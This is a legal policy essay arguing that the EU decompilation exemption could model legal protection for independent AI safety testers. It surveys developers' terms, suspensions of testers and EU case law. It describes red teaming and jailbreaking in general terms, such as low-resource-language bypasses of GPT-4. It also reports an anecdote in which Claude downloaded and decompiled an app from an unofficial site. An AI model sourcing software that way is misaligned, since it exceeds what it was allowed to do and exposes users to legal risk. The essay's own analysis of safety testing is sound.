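# The EU decompilation exemption as a model for protecting independent AI safety testing

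## Why outside testers of AI systems face legal risk

People who test AI systems without the developer's permission often break its terms of use, and a company that dislikes their work can close their accounts or, in principle, take them to court. They have no protection comparable to the decompilation exemption, a rule of European Union copyright law dating from 1991. It lets people translate a program's machine code back into a form they can read, without the owner's consent, in order to make another program work with it.

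An independent tester is a person or body that tests an AI system and that the developer neither hired nor directs. An approved evaluator is an outside body that a developer or public authority has vetted and given access for testing. Much of their work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully to learn how it can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues that developers cannot do this job alone. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs, and they bring backgrounds that a developer's staff may lack. They also have no commercial tie to the developer.

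### What testers do

The simplest test of a deployed model, one that a developer already offers to users, needs only an account. The tester types requests and reads the answers, usually over the internet from a model running on the developer's servers. Testing the safeguards means trying to get past them, often with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model produce what its developer meant it to refuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released systems. One was that harmful requests could get past GPT-4's safeguards in languages for which little training text exists. But when a request fails, the tester often cannot tell whether the model itself refused, a separate filter caught the input, or the user interface cut the answer off.

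A single bad answer proves that a failure is possible. To learn how common the failure is, a tester has to run a script that sends the model hundreds or thousands of queries through an API, the channel a developer provides for other software. Researchers have used automated queries to search for new jailbreaks, and they have shown that models can leak private data from their training sets. The developer sees the queries but has to guess their purpose, and they can look much like model extraction, which is the copying of a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Extraction is usually called distillation when the answers are used to train another model.

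Other tests use a copy of a model or app that the tester has. Meta, for instance, released the weights of its Llama 2 model, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. A tester who has the weights can run the model on a private machine, examine its internal calculations and retrain it, without needing an account that could be suspended. With a closed model, the tester has at most an app on a phone or computer, and studying closely how the app works may require decompiling it. Of the things AI testers do, decompiling an app is the closest to what the EU rule covers.

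### The legal tools a developer could use

The most immediate legal risk for outside testers is breach of contract. Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close the account or sue if the tester breaks them. Copyright gives the rightholder (the copyright owner) control over copying and adapting a program, and decompilation involves both. Rules against circumvention, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, let a company sue someone who gets past a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer misuse laws, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allow lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given, and many violations are also crimes. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps secret, so a developer might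 use it against a tester who works out how a model or its filters operate.

It is unclear how well some of these apply to someone who types carefully worded prompts into a chatbot, but a tester without a lawyer has to take all of them into account.

### Company policies in 2024

Longpre and colleagues made the first detailed comparison of how developers treated outside testers. For the flagship systems of seven companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere), they read each company's public documents and marked whether it met a set of criteria fully, partly or not at all. The criteria for access were whether outsiders could see more than the model's final output and whether the company ran a programme for researchers. The criteria for protection and fair treatment included a legal safe harbour, an explanation when the company blocked something, and a way to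 appeal.

All seven companies had a policy on acceptable use, and most of the jailbreaking research that the group surveyed would have breached the terms of the popular systems. None offered a full legal safe harbour, meaning a rule or promise that shields a defined activity from legal action if the person meets stated conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made promises to people who look for conventional security holes, such as a way into other users' accounts, but those promises did not cover someone who got a model to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also kept the final say on whether a researcher had acted in good faith, meaning that they had tested to find and fix flaws and in a way designed to avoid harm. Because the company makes that decision, its promise gives little protection to a tester whose findings embarrass it.

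OpenAI and Cohere made exceptions. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the paper, though the paper still found its scope ambiguous. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing, provided that the tester reported any violating output immediately and used it only to document the result. Only OpenAI and Anthropic described in any detail how they enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification when they blocked a request, and the paper found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

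The comparison measured documents, and conduct could be milder. Longpre and colleagues themselves describe OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax.

### The main developers' terms in 2026

OpenAI now has the bluntest wording on outside testing. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and, separately, "circumventing our safeguards", in a list that also includes terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited safety testing", and the ban is in tension with the safe harbour it added for academic safety research in 2024. The policies also permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", in a passage about training rival models. An uninvited tester who measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests could therefore be doing permitted evaluation or prohibited safety testing, and the policies do not make clear which.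 OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case. The ban probably predates the current version, since the company's change log does not list it among the latest revisions.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, forbids users to intentionally bypass the company's guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization". Anthropic runs programmes through which people in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, but these seem meant for users whose own work the filters obstruct. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the Claude app but not the API, contain two other clauses that might worry a tester. One forbids conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to detriment of any type, "including reputational harms", and a well-publicised flaw could harm its reputation. The other makes users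 liable for the company's costs, including legal fees, arising from a breach or alleged breach.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars people from manipulating a model to get round its safety filters, but says Google may make exceptions on scientific grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Google decides whether to make an exception, and a tester can't know beforehand what it will decide. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs the Grok chatbot and which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to August 2026, bars users from interfering with safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have written consent. This clause is stricter than the one in an earlier version, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which required only xAI's "official blessing".

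So at all four companies, anyone who wants to test the safeguards by bypassing them needs the company's agreement, which is a step towards becoming an approved evaluator.

Testers who query models in bulk face further restrictions. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to ChatGPT, forbid users to extract output automatically, and Anthropic bars scripts from its consumer service unless they connect with an API key. Both companies also restrict the use of answers to train other models. OpenAI's restriction applies even when someone collects answers for an evaluation and they are later used to train a substitute for its models. A tester who publishes a large set of model answers, as good scientific practice would suggest, therefore has reason to worry that someone will train such a model on them.

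Anthropic may limit or end a user's access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may do so once it determines that a user broke the rules, and it offers an appeal. OpenAI sends most disputes with ChatGPT users to arbitration, but it can still ask a court for an order against unauthorised use of its services or misappropriation of its intellectual property.

### Suspensions, threats and fear

There is little evidence of what companies have actually done to testers, as opposed to what their terms allow. The best documented harm is the loss of accounts. Longpre and colleagues know of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withhold nearly all the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot judge whether a given suspension was fair.

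The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who, with the scientist Gary Marcus, investigated what they called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave suspended users no refund, so their losses soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to start again. Southen co-authored the paper, so this is first-hand testimony from an interested party. The case also concerns copyright more than safety in the usual sense.

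Legal threats are rarer still. Longpre and colleagues describe no lawsuit by an AI developer against a safety tester. The closest example they report comes from *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, which the company asked the court to dismiss, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument as a defendant against an opponent with its own lawyers, but it showed that a developer was prepared to describe probing a model as hacking. Midjourney warned in its terms that it would pursue users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost the company money.

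Precedents from neighbouring fields are more worrying. Security researchers have faced claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Missouri threatened to sue a reporter who pointed out a flaw in a state website. People who study social media platforms have received cease-and-desist letters. AI testers who came from these fields would have learned to be careful.

Fear also affects how researchers test AI systems and share their results, according to Longpre et al., who drew on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues. Many researchers, they report, wait until someone else has tried a kind of test and then copy it closely. Some pick milder problems than they otherwise would, such as testing text when images or a model's use of tools might be more dangerous. Others show their results only to a few close contacts, because there is no settled practice for coordinated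 disclosure, in which a tester first tells the developer about a flaw and the two agree when to publish it.

The group says this sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone whom the risk kept from starting, which would make the problem look smaller than it is. But the group was campaigning for a remedy, and it gives no count of abandoned projects. It also observes that most red teaming in 2024 focused on OpenAI's models and on Meta's, which testers could download and use without anyone being able to cut them off. One would expect this pattern if testers feared losing their accounts, but OpenAI's models were also very capable and very widely used, which would have drawn researchers anyway.

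A California study by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later. They argue that companies' terms of service have "suppressive effects" on safety research because they threaten anyone who does it with a ban or legal action. They cite an open letter of March 2024 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour. The study adds authority to the claim but no new data, since it rests on earlier work, and Bommasani had also co-written the 2024 paper. The signatures show that the worry is widespread among people who know the field, but they don't measure how much testing was deterred.

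This evidence suggests that testers are much more likely to lose an account than to be sued. Losing an account is the lesser penalty, but it is enough to deter them because they need the same accounts for the rest of their work. A law or promise against suing testers would leave the most common sanction in place, so some researchers also ask for a technical safe harbour, a developer's promise not to suspend or block the accounts of people doing protected research.

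### The European rule

EU law settled a related conflict over software thirty-five years ago. A person who may lawfully use a program may decompile it without the rightholder's consent where that is indispensable for interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange information and use what they have exchanged. That person may use the results only for that purpose, and a contract cannot remove the right. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* reflects this rule by banning decompiling "except to the extent this restriction is prohibited by applicable law". It also bans bypassing safety mitigations, in the same list but with no such exception.

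The European rule is interesting for AI because it has a purpose limit, a condition that protects an act, or the use of its results, only for a named aim. A legislator could in theory write one for safety testing. But a jailbreak that a tester writes to report a flaw may be word for word the one a criminal would use, and the developer receives the same text from both. A rule based on purpose might therefore protect the criminal as well as the tester.

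## What the EU decompilation exemption allows and forbids

The decompilation exemption is Article 6 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), which sets out how member states must protect computer programs. Schmitz notes in *Time for Updating the 2009/24 Directive* (2025) that the 2009 text repeats the 1991 directive unchanged. A directive takes effect through national laws, but Weston reports in *Improving interoperability by encouraging the sharing of interface specifications* that most member states copied Article 6 word for word. Its exact wording therefore matters across the EU.

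In a hypothetical example, a small firm wants to help businesses leave a popular accounting program. The program saves each company's books in a file format that the program's owner has never published. The firm has bought a licence for the program and plans to sell a converter that turns those files into a form other accounting programs can open.

### Why the firm needs an exemption

Copyright in a program protects its expression, which is mostly the code. Anyone may use the underlying ideas and principles, including those behind the program's interfaces, the parts that exchange information with other software, hardware or users. Weston counts file formats as interfaces, so knowing how the accounting files are laid out, or writing new code that reads them, does not by itself infringe copyright.

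Customers usually receive a program only as machine code. The program contains the rules for reading the files, but the firm cannot see them without decompiling it, and Article 4 reserves the copying and translation involved to the rightholder. The reserved acts include any reproduction, "permanent or temporary", of all or part of the program, and any translation, adaptation or other alteration. They also include running the program, so far as the computer has to make a copy in its memory to do so. Weston compares shutting people out of a program's ideas in this way to a copyright in a book that stopped the buyer from reading it.

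Articles 5 and 6 give some of this back to users. Under Article 5(1), someone who has lawfully acquired a program may make the copies needed to use it as intended, unless the contract specifically provides otherwise. This lets the firm install the accounting program and keep its own books, but permission to study the program comes from later provisions.

### Studying the program while it runs

Article 5(3) is a good place for the firm to start because it has far fewer conditions than Article 6. Anyone who has a right to use a copy of a program may, without the rightholder's permission, "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to work out the ideas and principles behind any element of it. They must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program in ways they are already entitled to.

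In *The EC Directive on the Legal Protection of Computer Software*, written soon after the directive passed, the lawyers Palmer and Vinje read this as covering every technique short of decompilation. Their examples include running tests, recording the messages a program sends to other devices, and looking at the raw machine code on a screen. Users must be entitled to perform the acts involved, so they must stay within the licence. If the licence covers one named computer, a firm cannot install the program on another to study it.

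The firm enters an invoice for 100 euros, saves the file, changes the amount to 101, saves it again and compares the two files. After a few hundred such trials, it knows where the program stores names, dates and amounts. The firm is doing this to build a converter, but Article 5(3) does not require the purpose to be interoperability. The firm could use the same method to learn how the program calculates depreciation, whether out of curiosity or to help it compete. It may also publish whatever it finds.

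Article 5(3) restricts the means by which users may analyse a program. Huet and Ginsburg (1992), in *Computer Programs in Europe*, conclude that users may analyse a program as fully as they like but may not decompile it under this article. They found this hard to reconcile with the rest of copyright law. They compare it to an artist X-raying an older painting to see the brushwork and the painter's revisions. The X-ray plate might count as a copy, but copyright law would most likely tolerate it. The directive treats decompilation, the software equivalent of the X-ray, as a separate act and puts it under much stricter conditions.

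### When the firm may decompile

Suppose the trials show everything except how to read the program's tax records. The program compresses these records into a block that looks like random digits. The instructions for unpacking it are in the code, and comparing files does not reveal them.

Article 6(1) allows the firm to copy and translate that code where doing so is "indispensable to obtain the information necessary" for the interoperability of an independently created program with other programs. A converter fits this condition well because its whole function is to let programs exchange information and use it. "Independently created" means that the firm must write the converter itself, not assemble it from the code it has decompiled.

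The directive does not define "indispensable". Palmer and Vinje read it as a strict requirement of technical necessity, but they expected courts to apply it sensibly and not to require endless black-box testing, which examines a program's behavior without looking at its code, before anyone could decompile it. They also found no clear indication of who bears the burden of proof, and presumed that each country's law would decide. The firm should therefore keep records of its failed trials.

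It must also meet three conditions. One is that the work must be done by a licensee, someone else with a right to use a copy, or a person authorised by one of them. The firm qualifies through its own licence, and it could also qualify by working on behalf of a customer who had one. Someone with a pirated copy would not qualify, and it is doubtful whether someone who can only access a program over the internet, as with most AI models, has a "copy" to use.

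The information must also not have been "readily available" already. If the owner had published the format on its website, the firm would have to use that. The firm probably does not have to ask the owner for the information. Palmer and Vinje point out that the EU institutions considered several versions of such a duty and rejected all of them. But the owner might offer a description of the format for 50,000 euros. Weston notes that the text does not make clear whether an owner may charge, how much, or how complete the information has to be. The legal scholar Noam Shemtov has proposed adding "under fair and reasonable terms" to resolve this.

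An owner could try to prevent decompilation by publishing information about its program's interfaces. Huet and Ginsburg think this only partly works, because an owner will naturally describe only the interfaces it meant to provide, and the exemption also covers interfaces the owner never intended. For example, a leaflet about the accounting program's official export button, which leaves out the tax records, would not stop the firm from investigating the full file format.

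Finally, the firm may decompile only the parts of the program that are necessary for interoperability. This limit is reasonable but hard to follow, because the firm cannot tell which part unpacks the tax records until it has decompiled a good deal of the rest. Huet and Ginsburg concluded that the entire program might in effect be open to decompilation, and that the meaningful restrictions were those on using the results. Palmer and Vinje were less troubled, since decompiling was so slow and expensive that no developer would do more of it than necessary. The European Commission had also called decompilation "a lengthy, costly and inefficient procedure" in 1989.

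That is no longer true. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from SRE-Bench, a test that gives AI models standard reverse engineering tools and compiled programs they have not seen before. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the problems. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program. The paper also describes a man who wanted to connect a home battery to his own system. Anthropic's Claude downloaded the manufacturer's app, decompiled it, and had a working connection within an evening. Claude got the app from an unofficial download site, which under the EU rule might have raised the question of whether anyone had a right to use that copy. The paper is mainly about American law, but the cost has fallen everywhere. Our accounting firm could decompile the whole program about as easily as the part it needs, so expense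 now does little to reinforce the legal condition.

### What the firm may do with the results

Article 6(2) restricts what the firm may do with the unpacking method once it has it. The firm may use the information only to make its independently created program interoperable, and may give it to others only when that interoperability requires it. It may not use the information to develop, produce or market a program "substantially similar in its expression", or for any other act that infringes copyright. These restrictions do not apply to facts the firm learned under Article 5(3), although it still may not copy the owner's code.

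| What the firm does next | With facts from the decompiled code | With facts from watching the program run |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a converter | Lawful | Lawful |
| Publishes the file format | Unlawful, beyond what its own converter requires | Lawful |
| Reports a security flaw | Unlawful on a literal reading | Probably lawful |
| Builds a rival accounting program | Lawful if it uses only interface information and writes its own code | Lawful if it writes its own code |

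The exemption is meant to allow products like the converter, and the firm may sell as many copies as it likes. It can reduce the risk of copying by using a clean room, in which one team decompiles the program and describes the format, and another team, which has never seen the code, writes the converter from that description. Huet and Ginsburg consider passing the description between teams consistent with the ban on sharing, because it is needed to make the converter. The firm may also tell its customers some of what it learned. Palmer and Vinje give the example of a manual with the interface details customers need to make their own software work with the new product.

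Occasionally a converter will need a few lines that closely resemble the original, perhaps because the files can only be unpacked in one way. The directive has no express rule for this. Palmer and Vinje thought courts would probably allow it, because the similar lines were too few to matter, too unoriginal for copyright to protect, or the only ones that would work. The Commission took the last of these views in 1989.

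**Publishing the format.** A full description of the accounting files would be useful to other developers and would contain none of the owner's code, so copyright would not ordinarily prevent the firm from publishing it. Article 6(2)(b) nevertheless prohibits the firm from publishing the part it learned through decompilation. The firm may give that information to others only when necessary for the interoperability of "the" independently created program, and the word "the" limits this exception to the firm's own converter. Another developer who wants to write a different converter has to buy a licence and decompile the program again.

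The firm may publish the layout of names, dates and amounts, because it worked those out by comparing files, but it must leave out the layout of the tax records. Huet and Ginsburg describe the directive as open to the criticism that it created a hybrid, "half copyright and half trade secret". This case is a good example, because the program is on sale to everybody, yet the law helps to keep part of its workings confidential.

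Weston would delete the ban on sharing and change "the" to "an" in the remaining limit on the purpose of decompilation, so that engineers could decompile an interface in order to describe it for others. Several people interviewed for that study, in and around the 3D design software industry, were surprised that sharing was not lawful, because they knew of engineers who did it. Ten interviews in one industry cannot show how common the practice is, but they suggest that some engineers break this rule without knowing it exists.

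**Reporting a security flaw.** While reading the code that unpacks the tax records, the firm notices a mistake it wasn't looking for. A specially altered accounting file, such as an emailed invoice, could make the program run an attacker's instructions and let the attacker take over a bookkeeper's computer.

On a literal reading of Article 6(2), the firm is not allowed to tell anyone about the flaw. It learned of the flaw through decompilation, and a warning would serve security rather than interoperability, since the converter works without the warning. The article has no exception for public safety, or even for telling the owner. An owner would have little reason to sue a firm that privately told it about a dangerous mistake, and it could give permission, but the firm would then depend on the owner's goodwill. The firm might have a better argument if its converter also wrote accounting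 files and could accidentally produce a dangerous one, because some disclosure could then be necessary for the two programs to work together. Whether the firm may warn people would thus depend on how the flaw happens to relate to the converter.

Article 6 would not cover a firm that decompiled the program to look for flaws. *Cybersicherheitsforschung und das Urheberrecht* (Spindler, 2023), a short overview of German copyright law for cybersecurity researchers, states that the German provision based on Article 6 permits decompilation only to achieve interoperability.

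Other EU laws encourage people to report this kind of problem. Rampášek and Mesarčík (2025) explain in *Rethinking Cybersecurity Research Governance* that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure procedure and a public contact point, and lets outsiders report flaws to the authorities. Separate rules under the NIS2 Directive, which covers essential services and digital infrastructure, also provide for such reports. But Rampášek and Mesarčík find that those rules give no legal protection to the people who make the reports, and that EU law as a whole has no coherent framework for protecting security researchers. The accounting program's owner could therefore be legally required to provide a contact point for reports that the firm has no clear right to send.

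The firm might try to get round the problem by running its own copy of the program, opening a faulty file and watching the program crash. It could then claim to have learned of the flaw under Article 5(3), which does not restrict sharing. This claim would be fairly convincing if the person who ran the test had never seen the code. If the firm used the code to design the faulty file, the owner could object that it had used decompiled information for a forbidden purpose. There is also some doubt whether a programming mistake is one of the "ideas and principles" that Article 5(3) allows people to look for. Recital 14, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation, is broader and refers simply to acts needed to observe, study or test how the program functions.

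Repairing the flaw is treated differently from reporting it, because Article 5(1) covers error correction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a buyer may decompile a program to correct errors without meeting the conditions of Article 6, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021). IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* adds that the buyer must still respect the conditions in the contract and may not use the result for any other purpose. At best, the firm could therefore repair only its own copy.

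**Building a rival.** The firm that sells the converter now decides to write its own accounting program. The directive does not forbid this. Article 6(1) refers to interoperability with "other programs", which need not include the one that the firm decompiled. Palmer and Vinje quote the Commission's statement that the new program "may compete with the decompiled program". Huet and Ginsburg give the example of a computer maker who decompiles the basic software of an IBM PC to write a substitute, so that applications written for IBM's machines will run on the new ones. The firm's program is likewise allowed to open a customer's old accounting files, which makes it much easier for the customer to switch.

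The firm must write its own code, as any competitor would. More unusually, the exemption also restricts its use of ideas. Suppose that, while looking for the tax records, its engineers found a clever method of matching bank payments to invoices. Copyright does not protect the method, and they could use it freely if they had worked it out by watching the program run. But Article 6(2)(a) forbids them to put it in their product, because they found it in decompiled code and it has nothing to do with reading files. Palmer and Vinje likewise conclude that a developer may not decompile a program just to study a new algorithm and then compete with it. This would be difficult to enforce, since the owner would see only that a rival had a similar feature and would have to show where the idea came from.

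### The Berne test, contracts and other laws

Article 6(3) adds a general safeguard from the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on copyright. It bars any interpretation of the exemption that would let people use it in a way that "unreasonably prejudices the rightholder's legitimate interests or conflicts with a normal exploitation" of the program. Palmer and Vinje call this safeguard a "potential wild card" but doubt that it will seriously trouble developers of compatible software. Huet and Ginsburg thought its effect was hard to foresee, since nobody had clearly defined "normal exploitation" even for ordinary books.

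If the accounting program's owner sold its own converter, sales lost to a lawful competitor's cheaper one could hardly count by themselves as interference with normal exploitation. The exemption allows whole rival programs, which could cost the owner far more.

The owner might also point out that the firm accepted a licence banning all reverse engineering. But Article 8 makes contract terms contrary to Article 6 or Article 5(3) "null and void". Austria's version of the rule, in JUSLINE's *§ 40e UrhG Dekompilierung*, adds that nobody can validly waive the right to decompile. An owner also cannot avoid Article 5(3) by allowing customers to run the program only for their bookkeeping. Palmer and Vinje consider a ban on running the program to learn its principles unenforceable if the customer may run it at all. However, Article 8 protects only what Articles 6 and 5(3) allow. A term that forbids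 decompiling the program to hunt for security flaws does not conflict with Article 6, which gives no right to do that.

Article 8 also does not override other areas of law, such as patents and trade secrets. If the owner had a patent on its method of packing tax records, the firm could comply with every part of Article 6 and still infringe the patent by selling the converter. Weston found no general exception in patent law for interoperability, apart from one in the EU's unitary patent system.

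The law on trade secrets is less clear. The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive generally allows people to take apart a product that is on the market, unless they are under a "legally valid duty to limit the acquisition of the trade secret". Weston thinks the restrictions in Article 6 of the Software Directive could amount to such a duty, though the courts will have to decide. If the restrictions do count, a developer who decompiled the accounting program for a purpose other than interoperability could face a trade secrets claim as well as a copyright claim.

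## How the exemption was made and how it has worked since 1991

The decompilation exemption was a compromise between two groups of computer companies that lobbied hard while the European institutions were writing their first law on software copyright. Large suppliers, including IBM, Digital Equipment and Apple, wanted copyright to stop rivals from decompiling their programs, because they saw decompilation as a first step towards copying. Companies that made compatible products, including Bull, Olivetti and Fujitsu, said they often had no other way to find out how to connect to the large suppliers' systems.

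### What each side won

The European Commission's first proposal, of January 1989, suited the large suppliers because it gave programs copyright protection and contained no exemption for decompilation. In the accompanying memorandum, however, the Commission wrote that copyright would leave others free to write similar or even identical programs if they did not copy, and that competitors could make compatible products once independent analysis had shown them the ideas a program used. The Court of Justice of the EU cites the first passage in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012) and the second in *Sony Computer Entertainment Europe* (2024). But some of a program's ideas appear only in its machine code, which the proposal gave competitors no lawful way to read.

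The European Parliament called for a right to decompile in July 1990. The Commission included one in its revised proposal of 18 October, and ministers from the member states agreed to it with few changes on 13 December. The directive followed on 14 May 1991, and EU Monitor's *Directive 1991/250* gives 1 January 1993 as the deadline for putting it into national law.

Makers of compatible products won a right to decompile that no contract could take away, and large suppliers won strict limits on its purpose and on sharing the results. Security research was not part of the dispute, and the exemption gave no right to researchers who wanted to look for flaws but had no product to connect.

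### When reverse engineering was not enough

Permission to decompile a program is of limited use if the program is very complex and its owner keeps changing it. Microsoft's rivals had this problem with work group servers, the machines that store an office's files, run its printers and manage its users' accounts. In September 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for the information that would let its Solaris system work fully in offices that ran Windows, and Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the Commission found that withholding such information from competitors was an abuse of a dominant position. It fined Microsoft more than €497 million for this and one other abuse, according to SCL's *Microsoft v EU Commission*. In 2007 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's second-highest court, upheld most of the decision.

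Microsoft argued that its rivals could manage without the information and listed five other methods, such as using standard internet protocols or adding software to the Windows machines. The Commission had also considered reverse engineering and rejected it as a substitute.

The court's discussion of Samba shows why. Samba's developers used reverse engineering to help them write a program that let servers running Linux, a free operating system, work with Windows. The program achieved some interoperability but lost much of it when Microsoft released Windows 2000. By October 2003 a Linux server could join a network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and machines, as an ordinary member but not as a domain controller, the kind of server that checks who may log on. The Commission told the court that only three of the more than 100 organisations in its 2003 market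 enquiry made significant use of Linux with Samba. Microsoft conceded that none of its five methods gave rivals the degree of interoperability that the Commission required.

This evidence concerns reverse engineering in general, including the study of messages that programs exchange. The court did not ask whether Samba's developers had used Article 6, or whether they could have done better by decompiling more.

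Microsoft also relied on the software directive, arguing that full interoperability meant only that someone at a Windows PC could reach all the functions of a rival's server. The court disagreed because, under the directive, programs must be able "mutually to use" the information they exchange, which makes interoperability a two-way relationship. The court added that competition law, which ranks above the directive, governed the case in any event. The Commission could therefore require as much interoperability as rivals needed to stay viable in the market.

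Under competition law, even a dominant company may normally refuse to license its intellectual property. A refusal can be unlawful in exceptional circumstances, when it:

- concerns something indispensable for business in a neighbouring market;
- excludes all effective competition there;
- prevents a new product for which there is potential demand; and
- has no objective justification.

The court held that the Commission was entitled to find all this in Microsoft's case. Microsoft had to give competitors a detailed description of its protocols, though it could keep its source code secret.

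Article 6 only stops an owner from suing over decompilation and does not require the owner to disclose anything. Competition law can compel disclosure, but only from a dominant company, and in the Microsoft case nine years passed between Sun's letter and the judgment. Even after the order to disclose, the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million in 2008 for failing to give competitors access on reasonable terms. IBTimes UK's *EU Court Rejects Microsoft’s Antitrust Appeal, Lowers Fine Slightly* reported that the EU court later upheld the fine but reduced it slightly.

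### Copying what a program does

SAS Institute makes software for statistical analysis, and its customers write their own scripts for it in the SAS Language. Those scripts ran only on SAS Institute's software until World Programming Ltd (WPL) saw a market for an alternative and wrote a program that ran them and, with minor exceptions, produced the same results. SAS Institute sued in England, and the English court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. In such a reference, the Court of Justice explains the law and the national court then decides the case.

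WPL had bought copies of a version called the Learning Edition and studied how they behaved, without seeing the source code or decompiling the program. The Court of Justice of the EU held that copyright in a program does not protect the program's functions, the language in which users write scripts for it, or the format of its data files. It reasoned that protecting functions would let companies monopolise ideas and hold back technical progress.

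This ruling supports the accounting firm in the earlier example to the extent that it learned the file format by comparing saved files. It gives less support for the part the firm had to decompile, because the court warned that someone who obtained the code dealing with a language or file format, and used it to write similar elements, could be copying part of the program. The court also left open whether a language or format might have ordinary copyright protection as a work in its own right.

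The case also concerned how far a licence can restrict study. WPL had clicked to accept the Learning Edition's licence, which allowed only "non-production" use, and the English court found that WPL had gone beyond this. But the Court of Justice held that an owner cannot use a licence to stop a licensee from working out a program's ideas while doing what the licence permits, or while loading and running the program as its use requires. This applies even if the licence does not cover the licensee's purpose. The licence can still limit the acts themselves, and the licensee must not infringe the owner's copyright.

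So the user's purpose matters much less under Article 5(3), which gives the right to study a running program, than under Article 6. An AI developer's ban on safety testing also restricts purpose, and the SAS ruling would be a strong argument against such a ban in the licence for a program that testers run on their own computers. It is much less clear that the ruling helps people who only send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

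### Decompiling to correct errors

Selor, the recruitment agency of Belgium's federal government, used applications developed for it by the software company Top System. The applications had errors that Top System did not agree to fix, according to Slaughter and May's *Bug off. What if your software provider won't fix errors?* Selor then decompiled some of Top System's software to switch off a faulty function. Top System sued for copyright infringement and lost. CMS's *Decompilation, defences and copyright* explains that Top System took the case to the Brussels Court of Appeal, which referred it to the Court of Justice.

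Top System argued that Article 6 was the only provision that allowed decompilation, so decompiling for any purpose except interoperability was unlawful. The court rejected this in 2021. Decompilation consists of copying and altering code, and Article 5(1) already allows a lawful buyer to do both where necessary to correct errors. A buyer who decompiles for that purpose therefore does not have to meet the conditions of Article 6. IPPT notes that switching off a function counts as correcting an error if the function was interfering with the proper operation of the application.

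Article 5(1) applies only "in the absence of specific contractual provisions". The law firm Wiggin reads the ruling to mean that a supplier cannot use this condition to ban error correction, though the contract may specify how the buyer corrects errors. This fits the directive's introduction, which lists error correction among the acts that a contract may not prohibit.

Buyers in the EU may therefore decompile a program to correct errors as well as for interoperability. In some ways error correction is the easier reason to rely on, since the buyer does not have to be writing another program or check whether the owner has already published the information. But it is also limited to its purpose, so buyers may decompile only as much as they need to correct the error.

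Selor already knew that its software was malfunctioning, so applying the ruling to a general search for unknown flaws would be a considerable stretch, although someone looking for security flaws could argue that nobody can correct an error without first finding it. On a literal reading, reporting the flaw to other users would also be a forbidden use of the result.

### Changing a running program's data

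Datel made add-ons for Sony's PlayStation Portable, a handheld games console. One let players of the racing game *MotorStorm: Arctic Edge* use the "booster" without limit and choose drivers that were normally locked until they had scored enough points. Another also removed the limit on the booster and let players control the console by tilting it. Sony argued that players who used these products were altering its software without permission. A Hamburg court partly agreed in 2012, but an appeal court dismissed Sony's claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the EU court.

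Datel's software ran at the same time as the game and changed the game's variables without changing its code. Variables are values that the game stores in the console's working memory while it runs, such as how much boost remains. The game then used the new values.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in 2024 that the directive does not protect the content of such variables if nobody could use that content to reproduce the program. The directive protects a program's source code and machine code because a person can recreate the program from them, and it aims to prevent unauthorised copying and piracy. Datel's products did not help anyone copy a game and worked only if the player was running Sony's original.

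The ruling is useful to testers of ordinary software, who often change values in memory to see how a program handles something unexpected. It suggests that this does not by itself infringe copyright in the program, as long as the code is unchanged. But the ruling is quite narrow. The court left the German court to check the facts and did not need to decide what counts as an "alteration" of a program. The Commission also wanted it to consider the EU's general copyright directive, but the court declined because the German court had not asked about it.

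### How much people use the exemption

None of these four cases involved a developer who had decompiled a program under Article 6 to make another program work with it. WPL got what it needed without decompiling, Selor wanted to repair its own software, Sony complained about changes to data in memory, and Sun wanted Microsoft to hand over information. The rulings therefore provide very little evidence of how the exemption works in its main use. They also don't cover disputes that ended in a national court or a private settlement.

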